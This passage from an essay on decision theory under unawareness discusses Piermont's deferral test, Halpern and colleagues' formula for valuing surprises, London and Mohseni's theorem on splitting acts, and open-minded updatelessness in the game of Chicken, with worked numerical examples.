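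Under the other principle, Preference Awareness Reflection, she should not predict that she will reverse her ranking of two acts if she will only become aware of more. If she did predict this, she would be willing to pay to stop herself from acting on the later ranking, and so to act on less knowledge. Paying to bind oneself can make sense for someone who expects to know less later. The father of two sleepless toddlers, for example, might have a vasectomy because he expects to forget what it was like, or at least to remember it less vividly. That reason doesn't apply to her, because she expects to know more.

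This principle compares two acts she already has in mind. She can still expect to find a third act that is better than both, and that expectation is her reason for looking.

### Paying to put off a choice

Asking someone about an option missing from her list makes her aware of it, so an observer needs another way to find out whether she suspects a gap. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, found a test that avoids this problem. In his example, Hal's mother will buy him a new phone in six months but wants his instructions today. If Hal is unsure only about prices and features, he can leave conditional instructions, such as "buy the first phone if it costs less than the second". If he suspects that there may be a better phone he has never heard of, no instructions he can write will cover it. He may then pay to put off the decision rather than commit to any plan.

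Piermont proved that a fully aware agent is always willing to commit to some conditional plan. An agent who would rather pay to wait than accept any such plan must therefore be aware that there are things she is unaware of. This also explains why the walker might pay extra rent for a cottage with an empty hook in the hall, which Kreps's model could not explain. For her, no instruction about when to hang up the umbrella and when to hang up the jacket would replace the empty hook.

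To measure the effect, an experimenter asks for her best plan and the smallest payment that would persuade her to commit to it. He draws a sum at random. If it is at least as large as the payment she named, he gives her that sum and carries out her plan. If it is smaller, she chooses later. Her answer affects whether he pays but not how much, so she has no reason to exaggerate. She supplies all the options herself, so the question does not draw her attention to new ones. Outside the model, the experimenter would have to let the plan depend on everything she is unsure about, including her own future tastes. Otherwise ordinary uncertainty could explain why she waits.

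Learning about one option can make an agent suspect that there are more. In one example, Hal's mother offers him a summer job writing a program in one of the two programming languages he knows. She knows of a third language that would suit them both better. But if she mentioned it, he would realise how little he knew, raise his estimate of what he could achieve on his own, and turn down the job. So she says nothing, and they sign a contract that is worse for both of them. Similarly, hearing about the jacket might lead the walker to raise the value of her catch-all and keep looking instead of going for a walk.

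### The chance of a surprise and its worth

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, combine the probability of a surprise and its value in one formula. Their agent chooses repeatedly and assigns probabilities to causal models, which are sets of equations for how some variables determine others. In one example, the governor of a city in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty leads people to hunt snakes, which reduces their number. It does not occur to him that people might breed cobras for the bounty and let some escape. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but he gets −5.

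The governor had given this result a probability of zero, so ordinary conditioning does not determine what he should believe next. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each agent a second set of probabilities, which she uses when the evidence contradicts every model she thought possible. The governor cancels the bounty. Other agents never find out that they are wrong. The members of an imaginary tribe pray every morning because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise, and since they never miss a day, they see nothing that contradicts this belief.

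Neither the governor nor the tribe suspects a mistake. For an agent who does, the model needs two more quantities. The chance that act *a* will lead to something that none of her models can explain is *ξ*(*a*), and *v*\* is her best guess at what such a discovery would be worth, including its effect on her later choices. The value of the act is then

*ξ*(*a*) · *v*\* + (1 − *ξ*(*a*)) · (its ordinary value),

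where the ordinary value also includes future choices and any surprises they may bring. Suppose *ξ* is 0.1, *v*\* is 20 and the ordinary value is 5. The act is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The agent prefers it to a safe act worth 6 but not to one worth 8. To beat 8, *v*\* would have to be more than 35. The hope of a surprise therefore matters mainly when her familiar options are poor.

She revises *ξ* as she goes. If an uneventful attempt lowers it to 0.05, the act is worth 5.75 and she returns to the safe one. An agent may also expect a surprise to be bad. Suppose the governor had to decide about the bounty once and for all, and guessed that a surprise would be worth −5. The bounty would then be worth −5*ξ* − (1 − *ξ*) = −1 − 4*ξ*, so he should have left the snakes alone if he thought the chance of a surprise was more than one in four.

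All these surprises concern what causes what, and the set of actions stays fixed. The governor, for example, could have cancelled the bounty at any time. But we can apply the same formula to a missing act by treating the search for it as the action. For the cupboard under the stairs, this gives the walker 6.1, as before. The arithmetic is the same whether she is looking for a jacket she has forgotten or one that nobody has invented, but the numbers are much harder to defend for an invention.

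The formula also uses less information than Weitzman's rule for opening boxes, which uses the whole spread of possible prizes. Since *v*\* is a single number, the walker's guess at it must already allow for her freedom to ignore a bad idea.

### Splitting the best act

London and Mohseni try to prove that looking is worthwhile, instead of asking the agent to guess whether it is. They begin with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and think they can only divide it or fight over it. The two then realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Divide the orange" covered several acts, and one of them gives each person everything he wants. In a bargaining model in which the two sides want entirely different things, this doubles both payoffs.

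The theorem for a single agent uses Jeffrey's framework. Let *A* be the best act she has in mind, with utility *U*(*A*). She can stop to split it into two finer acts, *A*₁ and *A*₂, but she does not know in advance what the distinction will be. After the split they will have utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂, and *A*₁ will have a probability *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, given that she does *A*. The theorem has two main conditions:

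- Her present utility for *A* equals its expected utility after the split, so *U*(*A*) = E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂].
- She thinks there is some chance that *u*₁ and *u*₂ will differ.

If so, splitting the act has a positive expected gain. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them, so E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > *U*(*A*).

Suppose *A* is worth 5. She expects one half to be worth 8 and the other 2, but she does not know which, and she thinks the halves are equally likely given *A*. The first condition holds because 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. After the split she can choose the half worth 8, so splitting gains her 3. Under Good's theorem, she can gain by learning about the states before she chooses among the same acts. Here she gains because she can choose one half of *A*, when before she could only choose *A* as a whole.

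A similar result applies to an agent with two values that she cannot weigh against each other, such as keeping dry and having her hands free. If she thinks one half of an act might be better than everything else by both values, splitting the act has some chance of ending her dilemma. The result is true but adds little to the assumption.

When each split has a cost, the stopping rule is to continue as long as the expected gain from the next split is at least its cost. If the gains are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and each split costs 1, the agent should make two splits, for a net gain of 2.5. The rule assumes that each gain is smaller than the one before and that the gains approach zero. But a first split that gains little may lead to a second that gains more. If the gains were 0.5 and then 3, an agent following the rule would never begin, although making both splits would leave her 1.5 better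 off.

### Whether she can choose each half

The walker already knows one way to split "go without an umbrella" into two cases, going without on a dry day, which is worth 10, and going without on a wet day, which is worth 0. She can't choose between them, because she doesn't control the weather. But with a 0.6 chance of dry weather, the average is 6.0, her present utility for the act, so the formula seems to imply that she can get 10.

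London and Mohseni intend the pieces to be acts available to the agent, which excludes this case. But the agent does not yet know what distinction she will discover, so she cannot be sure she will control it. If she would control only half of the distinctions she might discover, and the others would leave her with the original act, the expected gain in the example with 8 and 2 falls from 3 to 1.5.

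### Probabilities for one's own acts

The theorem also requires her to have probabilities for what she will do. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied that an agent can have these for the acts she is deliberating about. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. One argument for this view is that if the walker thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she will go without an umbrella, she should consider £50 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if she does. But owning the ticket would give her an excellent reason to leave the umbrella at home, so the price she would pay for it does not measure any prior opinion about what she will do.

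Alan Hájek replied in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016) that this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure such probabilities, because offering the bet changes the probability it is meant to measure. This seems right. On Sunday evening the walker can be fairly sure that she will go out without an umbrella on Monday, and it would be strange if she lost that opinion as soon as she began to think about whether to take one.

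The theorem also requires these probabilities to have suitable values. After the split, the agent knows which half is worth 8. Her present utility for *A* must equal its expected utility after the split. If she is certain that she would choose the better half, its probability given *A* is 1, so *A* is already worth 8 today and splitting it gains her nothing. If she gives the better half a probability of 0.9, *A* must be worth 7.4 today, and the gain is 0.6. She gains the full 3 only if she would still think the two halves equally likely after learning that one is much better than the other. London and Mohseni assume that *q* is strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out an agent who is sure to choose the better half.

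The theorem makes better sense if *q* is the chance that each half would come about if she did *A* without noticing the distinction. For example, a dark cupboard might hold two coats, one worth 8 and one worth 2. Reaching in blindly is worth 5, and turning on the light first is worth 8. On this reading the gain is real, and she doesn't need to predict her own choice. But Jeffrey's desirability for *A* is an average over what she expects to do, so it may not be the right number to use in the theorem.

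(At one point, London and Mohseni measure the value of an act by its utility multiplied by its probability. If *A* has a probability of 0.5, this gives 2.5 before the split and only 2 for the half worth 8, so finding a better option would count as a loss. The theorem itself uses utilities alone.)

### Pricing what she has not thought of

In Jeffrey's framework, the walker can discover the hooded jacket by splitting an act she already has, going without an umbrella. As before, suppose this raises the act's desirability from 6.0 to 6.2. If she had been certain on Sunday that she would make such a discovery, the first condition of the theorem would have required her to value the act at 6.2 before she knew what she would be wearing. A walker who has never suspected that there is anything to discover does not satisfy the condition, and the theorem does not imply that she should be looking.

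Any act she has not considered has to come from the catch-all, so she must give the catch-all a utility before she can treat the discovery as a split. The theorem also assumes that the catch-all is her best act, which it may not be. Suppose her best act is worth 6 and the catch-all is worth 5. If the catch-all splits into acts worth 8 and 2, she gains 2. If it splits into acts worth 5.5 and 4.5, she gains nothing. To decide whether to look, she needs to know how widely the unknown acts vary as well as how good they are on average.

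The walker's record is the most obvious source for these numbers. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she should expect to be missing something in situations like those where she has missed something before, and in decisions above a certain level of complexity if decisions that complex have surprised her. Her record of 40 wet weeks gives a chance of 0.25 and an average worth of 0.8, although it leaves out any improvements she never noticed.

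A person can use analogy to extend the record to cases she has not met before. The policy-maker has never put particles into the stratosphere, but she may know that the unforeseen effects of other large technologies were mostly bad, and so lower the utility of her catch-all. Someone going to a film festival can likewise expect to like some genre she has never heard of, because she usually does. This seems better than treating the utility of the unknown as a measure of how much a person likes surprises in general, which is how Steele and Stefánsson read Karni and Vierø. But the utility she assigns depends on which past cases she counts as similar. A policy-maker who compares the particles with vaccines will assign a different utility from one who compares them with leaded petrol.

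Otherwise she has to stipulate the numbers. The formula with *ξ* and *v*\* permits this, since *v*\* is the agent's guess. An observer can often infer the guess from her choices, but she cannot use his inference to decide what to guess. She may do better to work backwards from the decision. If a surprise would be worth 20, the ordinary value is 5 and the safe act is worth 6, the risky act is better when *ξ* is more than 1/15, so she needs to judge only whether the chance of a surprise is above or below about 7 per cent. If she can't tell, she at least knows that her decision depends on it.

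*Unawareness as a computational constraint* proposes a way to know when to stop looking. If larger considerations tend to occur to people first, then the ones still missing are probably small. At some point, the chance that any of them would reverse the decision becomes low enough for the agent to accept. The proposal depends mostly on the assumption about order, and the parking experiments give a reason to doubt that assumption for acts. Far more students thought of the high-rise car park than of improving the trolley, which was the best action.

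### Plans made before the discovery

The walker could avoid some of these guesses by settling on a plan on Sunday and keeping to it whatever she thinks of later. This would be a mistake if she could change her mind without penalty, because her plan does not affect the weather and she gains nothing by ignoring a jacket. Being known for keeping to a plan can be an advantage, though, when other people respond to it.

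In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an agent should do when she has committed herself and then thinks of a possibility that would have changed her plan. They worry that early advanced AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything that matters. An "updateless" agent follows the plan that would have been best to adopt at the start, even if something she has learned since makes another act look better.

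Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, Alice and a man, head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. He moves first, but he can predict Alice's plan perfectly. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. If she plans to keep going whatever he does, he will foresee this and swerve. So her best plan is to keep going, although she would do better to swerve if he did keep going.

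Alice has not considered that some drivers are reckless and will keep going whatever she plans. The possibility occurs to her when the other driver keeps going. If she is "closed-minded", she ignores it and keeps going. If she is "open-minded", she asks what probability she should have given to a reckless driver at the start, and which plan would then have been best. If that probability is *p*, keeping going is worth −10*p* and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if *p* is more than 0.1. She does not raise *p* after seeing him keep going. If she did, an ordinary driver could frighten her into swerving more easily.

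| Alice's plan if the other driver keeps going | Against an ordinary driver | Against a reckless driver | Average if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An ordinary driver can exploit her open-mindedness. He keeps going so that she will think of reckless drivers and swerve, and she loses 1. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always both prevent such exploitation and be best by the probabilities she now thinks she should have started with. She could reconsider her plan only when doing so would not expose her to exploitation, but in this game she would then keep going and get −5 on average. Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded rule, which accepts some exploitation. Demski (2024) also argued for open-mindedness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

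In the discussion of *open minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that Alice gives up no expected value when judged by the probabilities she believes she should have had at the outset. This is a good answer if she knows those probabilities. If *p* is 0.05 instead of 0.5, keeping going is worth −0.5 and she should stand by her original plan. Macé and colleagues do not say how she should set *p*, so she has the same difficulty as the walker has with *ξ* and *v*\*.

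Alice has discovered a new kind of driver, but her own acts are still to swerve or keep going. Suppose she now notices a lay-by and would lose only 0.2 by pulling into it. Her old plan doesn't mention lay-bys, so a closed-minded Alice would have to decide whether pulling in counts as swerving. An open-minded Alice can compare the plans again. With *p* at 0.05, pulling in whenever the other driver keeps going is worth −0.2, better than the −0.5 she can expect from never giving way. An ordinary driver will foresee that she will pull in and keep going, so she now loses 0.2 to a driver who would otherwise have swerved.
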